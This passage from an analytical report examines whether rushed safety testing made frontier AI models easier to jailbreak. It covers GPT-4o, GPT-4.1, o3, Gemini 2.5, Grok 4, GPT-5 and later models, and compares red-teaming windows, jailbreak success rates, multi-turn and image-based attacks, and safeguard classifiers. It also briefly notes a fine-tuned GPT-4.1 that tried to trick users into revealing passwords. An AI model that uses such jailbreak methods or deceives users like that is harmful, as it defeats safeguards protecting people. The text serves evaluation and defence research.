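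A late model card is weak evidence of short testing. The testers may have finished on time while the writing, the legal review or a decision about publicity held up the document. OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks after releasing it. If a developer often publishes late, an outsider can learn very little about any particular model from the delay. In early April, critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro could fairly say only that nobody outside Google could check its testing.

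### GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never published a system card for it. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which did have a system card.

OpenAI hadn't followed this rule less than two months earlier, when the *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) also described its subject as "not a frontier model" but still gave pages of safety results. The rule would also be a poor one for jailbreaks, because a model that does worse than o3 on mathematics or coding might be easier to talk out of its refusals, and users could still get harmful answers from it. Without a system card, there are no published testing dates for GPT-4.1, but a missing or late record doesn't prove that testing was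 short.

GPT-4.5 is a better example of a developer doing less of the work that finds new jailbreaks. OpenAI itself reported that it relied on prompts from the red teaming of earlier models instead of prioritizing new human red teaming, because it judged the old prompts still hard enough to be informative. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on only 51% of one set of these prompts and 46% of another.

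This would satisfy the second link of the claim, that the developer cut the part of testing that finds jailbreaks, but OpenAI didn't blame a lack of time. The results also suggest that time wasn't the main obstacle. OpenAI already had these attacks, saw them succeed in about half of attempts, and released the model. A few more weeks of human red teaming would have added new attacks to the ones already known to work on the model.

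### Outside testers in 2025 and 2026

Outside testers now commonly get only a short time to test, and the evidence for this no longer depends on anonymous sources. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators still get "days rather than weeks", despite some recent improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

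Anthropic's releases had some of the shortest testing periods. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to miclchen's list, the institute had 8 days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November and 3 working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An AI model did much of the research for the list, which miclchen spot-checked, and miclchen advises readers to consult the original sources. The list's entries for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 match OpenAI's system cards.

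Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before launch, and decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. This is the clearest case on record of a test not being done because time was short, though Apollo specialises in deception, not jailbreaks.

Three working days may be enough for some jailbreak testing, since the UK institute's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work. Three days would leave little time to check a fix, though.

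The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, which is about 20 business days, but finished its evaluation in three weeks. Charnock and colleagues explain that with more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix tests that don't work and run them again. But they point out that the developer needs staff to oversee the work and may have to delay the release. They also describe limits that a longer window wouldn't remove, since outside evaluators often can't see a model's inner workings or learn how its safeguards operate.

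In 2026 governments began to influence testing windows too. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and postponed the wider release at the US government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says this was to allow safety evaluations first. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro. If the reports are true, the institute had no time to test those models before launch, but the cause was political rather than a developer's hurry.

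### What anonymous testimony can establish

Unnamed insiders are most reliable about events that they saw and that the developer could easily contradict. OpenAI confirmed the report that GPT-4o's testing took a single week. In June 2026 The Information reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI's chief executive had told staff about the limited release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI announced the same plan that week. Anonymity is a poor reason to dismiss such accounts, because confidentiality agreements may have left insiders little choice. In 2024 some OpenAI employees publicly asked AI companies to release workers from these agreements.

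Insiders are less reliable about whether the testing time was enough. A tester who wanted two months and got five days may call the testing reckless, while a manager who saw every planned test finish may call it sufficient. Both can be sincere, but neither has measured what more weeks of testing would have found.

Each person also sees only part of the work. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes companies testing models throughout development instead of relying on a final check. An outside tester who arrives in the last week may know nothing about the testing done in earlier months, and an employee on one team may not know what another team has tested.

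The number of sources is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Eight is a lot for a newspaper report, but OpenAI had more than 100 outside red teamers for GPT-4o alone, and people who are satisfied with their working conditions seldom contact journalists. The eight may also have worked on different models or heard the same story from the same colleague.

Developers also have an interest in the matter, and outsiders often can't check their replies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) made this complaint when the UK institute couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

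The testimony is strong evidence that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's dangerous-capability evaluations, and fairly good evidence that some testers of its 2025 models had much less time than their predecessors. It is much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the quoted testers complain about rushed, shallow testing and the checkpoints used, but none describes a jailbreak that the team would have caught with another week.

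The published windows vary so much by tester and type of test that a single figure for each release would be misleading:

| Release | Reported window | Kind of test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Safety testing as a whole | Financial Times, via The Decoder |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Washington Post, via Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About ten weeks before launch and six after | External red teaming | OpenAI |
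| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days | METR's autonomy tests | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | METR's autonomy tests | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Not disclosed | Internal tests before release, according to Google | Nolan and Kahn |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Not disclosed | No system card | Kahn and Nolan |
| o3, April 2025 | Days, for some less than a week | Evaluations by staff and outside groups | Financial Times, via City AM |
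| o3, April 2025 | 15 days, or three weeks | METR's autonomy tests | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks | METR's autonomy tests | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Less than a week | Tests by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | miclchen |
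| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days | Biology tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity group | miclchen |

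## What outsiders found after briefly tested or undocumented launches

A short or undocumented test supports the claim only if the model released after it was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Outsiders started attacking most of these models within days or weeks of launch, but few ran the same attacks on an older model. The most careful comparison involves GPT-4o, also the best-known case of shortened testing.

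### GPT-4o

In June 2024, about a month after GPT-4o launched, *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images. The researchers ran seven kinds of attack on both models, five with text and two with images. Four judges scored the answers: a program that looked for refusal phrases, Meta's Llama Guard classifier, ChatGPT, and GPT-4o itself. The researchers relied mainly on GPT-4o's scores because it was given both the request and the answer, while ChatGPT was given only the answer.

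GPT-4o resisted text attacks at least as well as GPT-4V in every comparison but one. The exception was a method that rewrites requests to make them more persuasive. Under one judge, it succeeded 62.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 62.2% on GPT-4V, a difference of two or three requests out of 520. Jailbreaks copied from the internet never worked on either model, probably because OpenAI had already blocked them. GPT-4o's hurried week of testing therefore didn't make it measurably easier to jailbreak with text than GPT-4V.

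Ying and colleagues also sent both models 2,000 harmful requests in plain words, with no jailbreak attack, and GPT-4o appeared to do worse. Averaged over 16 categories, it gave unsafe answers to 9.3% of requests, compared with 4.7% for GPT-4V. For requests about physical harm, the rates were 24.3% and 9.7%. When ChatGPT judged the same answers, the result reversed, with averages of 15% for GPT-4o and 33% for GPT-4V. But ChatGPT sometimes counted a bare apology as unsafe, and the other two judges also rated GPT-4o worse on average, so the increase is probably real. It could still come from a looser refusal policy rather than a fault.

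Results can vary even more than this depending on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. For attacks written in less common languages, the average success rate was 96.0% when judged by a keyword search and 2.7% when judged by a language model with detailed scoring instructions.

The clearest regression involved attacks that put the harmful request into a picture. Their success rate rose from 6% with GPT-4V to 48% with GPT-4o on malware requests, and from 8% to 48% on fraud requests. All four judges agreed that success rose. When the same requests came as plain text, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to only 14% of the malware requests and 12% of the fraud requests. Ying and colleagues still called the image attacks largely ineffective, because in many other categories a picture made a harmful answer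 less likely than plain text did.

OpenAI could have found this weakness without a longer testing window. Other researchers had published the attack in 2023, along with a set of pictures for it, and a program could have sent them all to GPT-4o in about an hour. Ying and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had built specific defences against such attacks. If so, OpenAI may have protected the older model better and failed to carry the protection over to GPT-4o. Ying and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it processes text and images together.

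Attackers could now speak their prompts as well as type them, but speaking gave them no measured advantage. In a small manual test with 200 recordings, the two most effective text attacks succeeded about 83% of the time when spoken and 89% when typed.

GPT-4o is still not a robust model. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), 30 attacks succeeded on average 74.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 78.8% of the time against the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o's rate alone therefore doesn't show that its rushed launch was to blame.

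### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. Eight days later SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025). The report said the new model was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse.

SplxAI set up both models as a chatbot for a wealth-management firm. The system prompt listed many security rules, such as discussing only finance and keeping certain passwords secret. SplxAI then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios in 11 categories, ranging from phishing and harmful content to profanity and mentions of competitors.

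The result depended heavily on the system prompt. SplxAI first used a prompt designed for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-4o by one figure in the report and three times as often by another. When SplxAI edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, the model did worse, carrying out nearly 30% of the requests outside the chatbot's job, against about 9% for GPT-4o. SplxAI then wrote a new prompt from scratch, and GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. A SplxAI data scientist told CyberScoop that the rewriting took four to five hours (*Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*).

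Chance alone would almost never produce the gap between 9% and 30% if SplxAI spread its scenarios evenly, because the two categories would then contain about 180 of them.

But the gap probably reflects a change in how the model follows instructions more than a loss of resistance to jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than earlier models. GPT-4o could infer from a prompt describing it as a financial adviser that it shouldn't write code for strangers, while GPT-4.1 was more likely to help unless the prompt clearly ruled it out. If OpenAI had simply trained GPT-4.1 to refuse less, a better-worded prompt should have helped much less than it did. To write such a prompt, though, customers have to rule out everything except the intended task, and the data scientist, Dominik Jurinčić, told CyberScoop that "explaining 'everything else' explicitly is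 very hard".

Improving a model's ability to follow instructions could make it more useful but also help attackers directly. *JailMeter* (2026), a study of 11 jailbreak methods, found that some smaller models resisted attacks better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the attacker's complicated instructions.

Many of the failures broke rules set by the chatbot's imaginary owner and weren't jailbreaks of OpenAI's refusals. SplxAI's examples include GPT-4.1 answering trivia questions and converting units, both of which OpenAI allows. Harmful content and phishing were also among the 11 categories, but the models differed mainly on off-topic requests and misuse of the chatbot.

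The recovery with the new prompt is less certain than the original gap. SplxAI never ran the new prompt on GPT-4o, so the two models might still differ when each has a prompt that suits it. SplxAI also developed the prompt through repeated testing, so it may work better against these attacks than against new ones. Outsiders can't repeat the full test because SplxAI withholds its list of scenarios as intellectual property.

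Longer testing would have changed little here, since OpenAI already knew that GPT-4.1 took instructions more literally. Its launch announcement didn't tell customers that they might need to rewrite their prompts, though a later post did. When CyberScoop asked about its testing policy, OpenAI pointed to passages that prioritize severe harms and models more powerful than the current frontier. Both replies suggest that OpenAI chose what to test rather than ran out of time.

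Owain Evans's research group found that, after extra training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 sometimes tried to trick users into revealing their passwords. Training on secure code had no such effect. This is a weakness in an altered model, not a jailbreak of the model OpenAI released.

### o3

The complaints about o3's testing were among the most serious, but outsiders who tested the model found it fairly resistant to misuse. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reports that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, and that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well. The result is more credible because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had little reason to favor o3.

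Alignment covers more than resistance to jailbreaks, and the companies didn't compare o3 with its predecessor, o1. The tests therefore can't rule out a regression, but they show no sign of one.

OpenAI released o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, together with o3. The two shared a system card, and METR tested both in the same three weeks. Yet o4-mini did worse than o3 in the exchange and, like GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, showed some willingness to help with misuse. Models from the same launch can evidently differ a good deal, so the length of the testing window can't fully explain how either behaved.

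The exchange also casts some doubt on the idea that GPT-4.1 was drastically worse than GPT-4o, since Anthropic had similar concerns about both.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

No outside group appears to have measured a jailbreak regression in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the late model card isn't evidence of one.

By contrast, in the automated test results that Google eventually published in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the March version broke the company's content rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its rate of violations in text was 7.0 percentage points lower, and the rate for an updated version in May was 8.6 points lower. Violations in other languages and in answers about images fell by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Google gives only the changes, not the rates, so a fall of 7 points could mean from 10% to 3% or from 50% to 43%.

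These figures are weak evidence about jailbreaks. Google states that they come from automated evaluations, not red teaming, so a model could do well on them and still be jailbroken by a determined attacker. The comparison also skips Gemini 2.0, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could have improved on Gemini 1.5 Pro and still be weaker than Gemini 2.0.

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) at the Qatar Computing Research Institute ran the same 46 tests on 121 models. Gemini 2.5 scored 0.8 points lower overall than Gemini 2.0 on a 100-point scale. The overall score averages nine qualities, including factual accuracy, fairness and privacy, so such a small drop doesn't show whether Gemini became easier to jailbreak.

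Google listed the main safety limitations of Gemini 2.5 Pro as its tone and its refusal of acceptable requests. A model that refuses too much can still be jailbroken, but excessive refusal isn't the fault one would expect if Google had rushed out the model with weak refusals.

### Grok 4

Grok 4 is the clearest example of a fast jailbreak. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the model on 9 July 2025, and NeuralTrust, an AI security company, jailbroke it two days later. SC Media's *New Grok-4 AI immediately jailbroken* gives success rates of 67%, 50% and 30% for three kinds of dangerous instructions. Neither xAI nor its testers seem to have published how long they tested Grok 4, so this case doesn't show that short testing led to the jailbreak.

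NeuralTrust also built its attack from two methods that were known before the model launched. Both spread an attack over several turns of a conversation. According to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*, a description of NeuralTrust's own method had appeared on 23 June, 16 days before the launch. The other method was older, so xAI could have tried at least that one before release.

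Other models shared Grok 4's weakness. Çelebi (2025) reports in *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* that NeuralTrust's approach had also worked on earlier GPT models and on Google's Gemini. Because the weakness affects several companies' models, it is hard to blame on one company's schedule.

Grok 4 resisted jailbreaks much better than Grok 3 when Deniz and colleagues tested both, scoring 73.2 to Grok 3's 47.4 on their scale, where 100 is best. Grok 4 rejected nearly all jailbreaks that used fixed prompts or encoded requests, but only 23% of those in which another AI model kept rewriting the prompt in response to Grok 4's answers. A model can therefore improve greatly on average and still be jailbroken by a persistent attacker in two days.

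Along with the improvement, Grok 4 refused more harmless requests than Grok 3 and scored 88.3 for handling them correctly, down from 94.4. The improvement also doesn't rule out a regression against NeuralTrust's attack, because Deniz and colleagues found that resistance to one style of jailbreak barely predicts resistance to another.

More than a year later, xAI's models still had serious weaknesses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse. By that standard, Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both had many universal jailbreaks, while the same searches found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 had none of the 10 universal biology jailbreaks that experts had helped to find in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in the four other fields. When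 a weakness lasts through several releases, how much the developer spends on safeguards, or how strict it wants them to be, is a likelier cause than a few lost weeks of testing before one launch.

### Jailbreaks and regressions

Two of these cases include a measured decline from one model to the next. GPT-4o handled certain image attacks worse than the earlier model did, and GPT-4.1 was worse at keeping to a customer's restrictions, though that failure is only partly a matter of jailbreaks.

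| Release | Outside test | Published | Older model in the same test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text jailbreaks | About a month after launch | GPT-4V | No regression |
| GPT-4o | Image attacks | About a month after launch | GPT-4V | Regression, especially on malware and fraud |
| GPT-4.1 | Attacks on a finance chatbot | 8 days after launch | GPT-4o | Regression with prompts designed for GPT-4o |
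| o3 | Misuse tests by Anthropic | Later in 2025 | GPT-4o, but not o1 | Did well |
| Gemini 2.5 | aiXamine's 46 tests | 2026 | Gemini 2.0 | Slightly lower overall score, which doesn't isolate jailbreaks |
| Grok 4 | NeuralTrust's jailbreak | 2 days after launch | None | Jailbreak only |
| Grok 4 | aiXamine's jailbreak tests | 2026 | Grok 3 | Improvement |

A quick jailbreak is weak evidence that a model's safeguards have got worse, because nearly every model is jailbroken quickly. Cisco (2026), which also sells AI security, attacked recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in multi-turn conversations. Even against the most resistant model, the attacks succeeded in 7.89% of cases. Suppose outsiders would jailbreak a model with worse safeguards in its first week 99% of the time and one with better safeguards 97% of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand,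 a first-week jailbreak would raise the chance that the safeguards had got worse from 50% to only 50.5%.

### Testers with something to sell

Much of the early news about jailbreaks comes from companies that profit from concern about them. SplxAI prepared its finance chatbot with a tool it also offers to customers. A few months later the company, under the name SPLX, judged GPT-5 not ready for business use by default and ended its report with an advertisement for its red teaming and protective software. Protect AI's *GPT-4.1 Assessment* used the company's own scanner and gave its highest risk score to GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller model than the one SplxAI had tested.

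A jailbreak is real even if the company reporting it has a commercial interest, but that interest affects which results reach the public. A company can test several models with many attacks and put the worst result in the headline. Even an honest comparison can mislead if it covers many categories. If a company compares two equally strong models in 11 independent categories, and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing the new model to be significantly worse, there is a 43% chance that this will happen in at least one category.

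Security companies sometimes publish favourable results. Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025) reports that Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, tested GPT-4.5 about two weeks after its release and found that it resisted 97.3% of jailbreaks. Only one of the 37 jailbreak prompts worked, but with so few prompts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 14% (at 95% confidence). GPT-4.5 gave unsafe answers about half the time on OpenAI's own collection of harder prompts. Both results can be accurate, because the failure rate depends so much on the choice of prompts.

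Academic researchers also have reasons to prefer striking results, but they more often publish enough for others to check. Deniz and colleagues released their datasets, settings and scoring programs, while SplxAI kept most of its scenarios private. But SplxAI did run its test on GPT-4o as well as GPT-4.1, which takes a security company little extra work once it has built its attacks. Without that kind of comparison, NeuralTrust's two-day jailbreak can't show whether Grok 4 was any weaker than Grok 3.

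## Releases that were tested at length and still broken

Developers reported extensive testing for GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but testers or outsiders got past the safeguards of all four before launch or within days of it. These models allow a rough check on whether hurried testing is the main reason that outsiders can jailbreak new models. If it were, models with long testing should hold up much better.

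The four releases aren't a random sample. Developers do the most testing on the models they consider most dangerous, and those models also attract skilled attackers. Heavily tested models could therefore be jailbroken as often as hastily tested ones, even if the testing made them stronger. A fair comparison has to consider whether someone found a jailbreak, how hard it was to find, and how much it unlocked.

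### GPT-5

OpenAI reports 5,000 hours of red teaming for GPT-5, but CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quoted a figure of more than 9,000 from the system card, so the lower number may be a correction. With about 400 testers, each spent an average of between 12 and 23 hours.

The security companies NeuralTrust, SPLX and Tenable claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its launch on 7 August 2025, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. They reported getting instructions for explosive or incendiary weapons. NeuralTrust needed three messages and Tenable four.

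Weaknesses that several groups can find so quickly are probably common. If OpenAI's testers made ten attempts an hour, 5,000 hours would give 50,000 attempts, enough for a 99% chance of finding a fault that appears once in 10,000 attempts. If they spent only a tenth of those hours on requests of this kind, they would still have had a 99% chance of finding a fault that appears once in 1,000 attempts. The system card listed violent attack planning among the red teamers' priorities. Most likely, the testers saw failures like these, and OpenAI either tolerated them or couldn't remove them all.

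NeuralTrust also reused the method it had published before its attack on Grok 4. CyberScoop reported that many of the weaknesses outsiders found were ones OpenAI had already discovered and patched in older models. If so, some of the old fixes didn't carry over to GPT-5, and a regression suite should have caught that within hours. However, the article doesn't list the weaknesses, and NeuralTrust's approach had also worked on earlier GPT models.

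OpenAI tested GPT-5 against known attacks. On StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, the model scored about as well as o3 and GPT-4o, so OpenAI saw no regression. But NeuralTrust and Tenable spread their attacks over several messages. StrongREJECT was a poor measure of resistance to such attacks, so another month of running it would have made little difference. OpenAI later replaced it with a harder test in which the attacker adapts over a whole conversation.

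#### SPLX's comparison with GPT-4o

SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) found what looks like a large regression. SPLX sent more than 1,000 adversarial prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o in three configurations. SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* gives the overall scores, on a scale where 100 is best:

| System prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 11 |
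| Basic | 81 | 57 |
| Hardened by SPLX | 97 | 55 |

With so many prompts, gaps of 18 to 42 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the scores measure resistance to jailbreaks is less clear, because they combine security, safety, trustworthiness and "business alignment", which includes refusing work outside a chatbot's job and not promoting competitors. A model without a system prompt has not been given a job, so GPT-5's score of 1.7% for business alignment in that configuration means very little. SC Media reports that with the basic prompt, GPT-5 scored 57.1% for safety and about 43% each for security and business alignment.

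The 42-point gap is the most striking of the three but probably the least reliable. Hardening the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 16 points and lowered GPT-5's by two. According to CyberInsider, SPLX hardened the prompt with its proprietary product. That product may have suited GPT-4o better, as the first prompts in SPLX's test of GPT-4.1 did.

The 18-point gap appeared in tests without a system prompt, so a badly matched prompt can't explain it. Part of the gap could come from OpenAI's new method of refusing requests, and part from the 15 months OpenAI had to patch GPT-4o against public attacks. It could also be a real regression. SPLX's totals don't separate these possibilities.

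Microsoft's red team reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model against attacks that included malware generation and fraud. Microsoft released products with GPT-5 on launch day, so it had as much reason to welcome a good result as SPLX had to publicise a bad one. The findings may be compatible, because a model can refuse to write malware and still ignore a company's instructions to discuss only that company's products.

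Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's co-founder, blamed OpenAI's priorities rather than its schedule. He told CyberScoop that developers compete on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks and care less about security. SPLX also found similar weaknesses in three other companies' models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok 4, according to United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering*.

### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with stronger defences against misuse for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) describes tighter restrictions on sensitive requests and protections against repeated misuse. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model checked the answers in them and blocked any that broke the rules.

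The universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in six hours got past all of this. It also worked while GPT-5.5 carried out long tasks over many turns, as a serious intrusion would require. In the institute's capability tests, described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 completed 71.4% of the expert-level hacking tasks, up from 52.4% for GPT-5.4. An equally strong jailbreak would therefore help an attacker more with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4.

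The configuration fault prevented the institute from confirming that OpenAI's repair worked. The final version blocked the severe jailbreaks from OpenAI's other cyber campaigns, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone reran the institute's jailbreak on that version. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-5.5 went on sale with that weakness.

The biology campaigns had a clearer outcome. Persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but the second layer caught the most serious cases, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked them.

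OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 with a weakness it had already measured, so more testing time before launch wasn't needed to find it. On a test of prompt injection through connected services, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, below GPT-5.4's 0.998. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published less than three months later, reports a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.5 on what appears to be the same test. The scores for older models didn't change, so OpenAI had probably fixed the weakness after launch.

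### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI said it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. Four private red-teaming organisations started work on 3 June 2026, 23 days before OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced the limited preview on 26 June and 36 days before the wider release on 9 July.

Unlike ordinary attackers, these testers could see the classifiers' verdicts in real time and the reasoning of the model that decides what to block. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch.

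OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 29 days on a thousand of them, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced Sol's hacking ability. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. When OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and reran the attack, the rate fell to 0%.

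Here OpenAI found a fault, fixed it and checked the repair, which is what people hope for when they ask for more testing time. But the 0% applies to only one attack, which OpenAI had used to design the repair.

The UK AI Security Institute got less reassuring results over several rounds of testing with OpenAI, in which it reported jailbreaks and then attacked the improved safeguards. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" these jailbreaks, which is a weaker claim than the one it makes about the private testers' findings. The institute expects further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

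An outsider would probably need longer than the institute did, because the institute also had inside knowledge of the safeguards. The AI Security Leaderboard's searches found no universal jailbreaks in Sol. OpenAI may have removed some by then, but the difference between the two results is also a reason to be cautious when testers with less access or expertise find none.

Despite all this work, Sol's own refusals were about as easy to get around as GPT-5.5's. The two models scored similarly on OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, which leaves out outer safeguards such as classifiers. The improvement came in those outer safeguards, which OpenAI says block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of previous models. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, though, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. Not all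 of those examples were jailbreaks, but cyber is also the field where the institute kept succeeding.

Sol refused the most severe biology requests slightly less reliably than GPT-5.5, with a safety score of 0.943, down from 0.958, while its score for answering harmless biology questions rose from 0.917 to 0.989. OpenAI evidently had enough time to find the drop in safety, which it called a "slight safety regression," and it released the model, relying on its other safeguards.

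### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. In the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

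Fable 5 stayed on the market for three days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow. It reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

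Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the bypass down. Its first account, on 12 June, mentioned only minor, known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. But Anthropic named the models it had used for comparison, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the claim. Amazon is also unlikely to exaggerate Claude's faults for profit, because it offers Claude through its cloud service.

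Fable 5's unusually strict refusal policy matters when judging how serious the bypass was. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got past the classifiers only on requests within this margin.

A policy like this creates more refusals for outsiders to bypass. If Haiku 4.5 writes a piece of code on request but Fable 5 is supposed to refuse, getting that code from Fable 5 counts as a jailbreak, even though the attacker could have got it from Haiku 4.5. A count of reported bypasses can therefore make the more cautious model look less secure.

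Fable 5 may also have been the hardest Claude model to jailbreak. Anthropic claimed in its statement that testing found the model's safeguards "substantially more effective" than those of any previously deployed model. If that is right, Fable 5 was jailbroken even though its safeguards had improved on those of earlier models. Anthropic's statement includes no attack success rates, but the AI Security Leaderboard did not find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, which is some independent evidence that the safeguards were strong.

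The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

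More testing before launch might have exposed Amazon's bypass, but it is unclear how much more would have been enough. The testers had already spent thousands of hours, and the government knew of the bypass within three days of the launch. The testers may have concentrated on universal jailbreaks and paid little attention to narrow ones. If so, changing their instructions would have helped more than another week of testing.

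### Testing hours and stronger safeguards

The four releases show that long testing does not always prevent jailbreaks, though it may still make them rarer, harder to find or less harmful.

Developers reported thousands of hours of testing for both GPT-5 and Fable 5, but the results differed greatly. Attackers got past GPT-5's refusals in a few messages, and one attacker used a method that was already public. The Fable 5 bypass that set off the export controls apparently gave no more help than weaker models did. The number of testing hours can't explain this difference. Anthropic's larger repair team and its willingness to block harmless requests are more plausible reasons, although the attackers also wanted different things from the two models.

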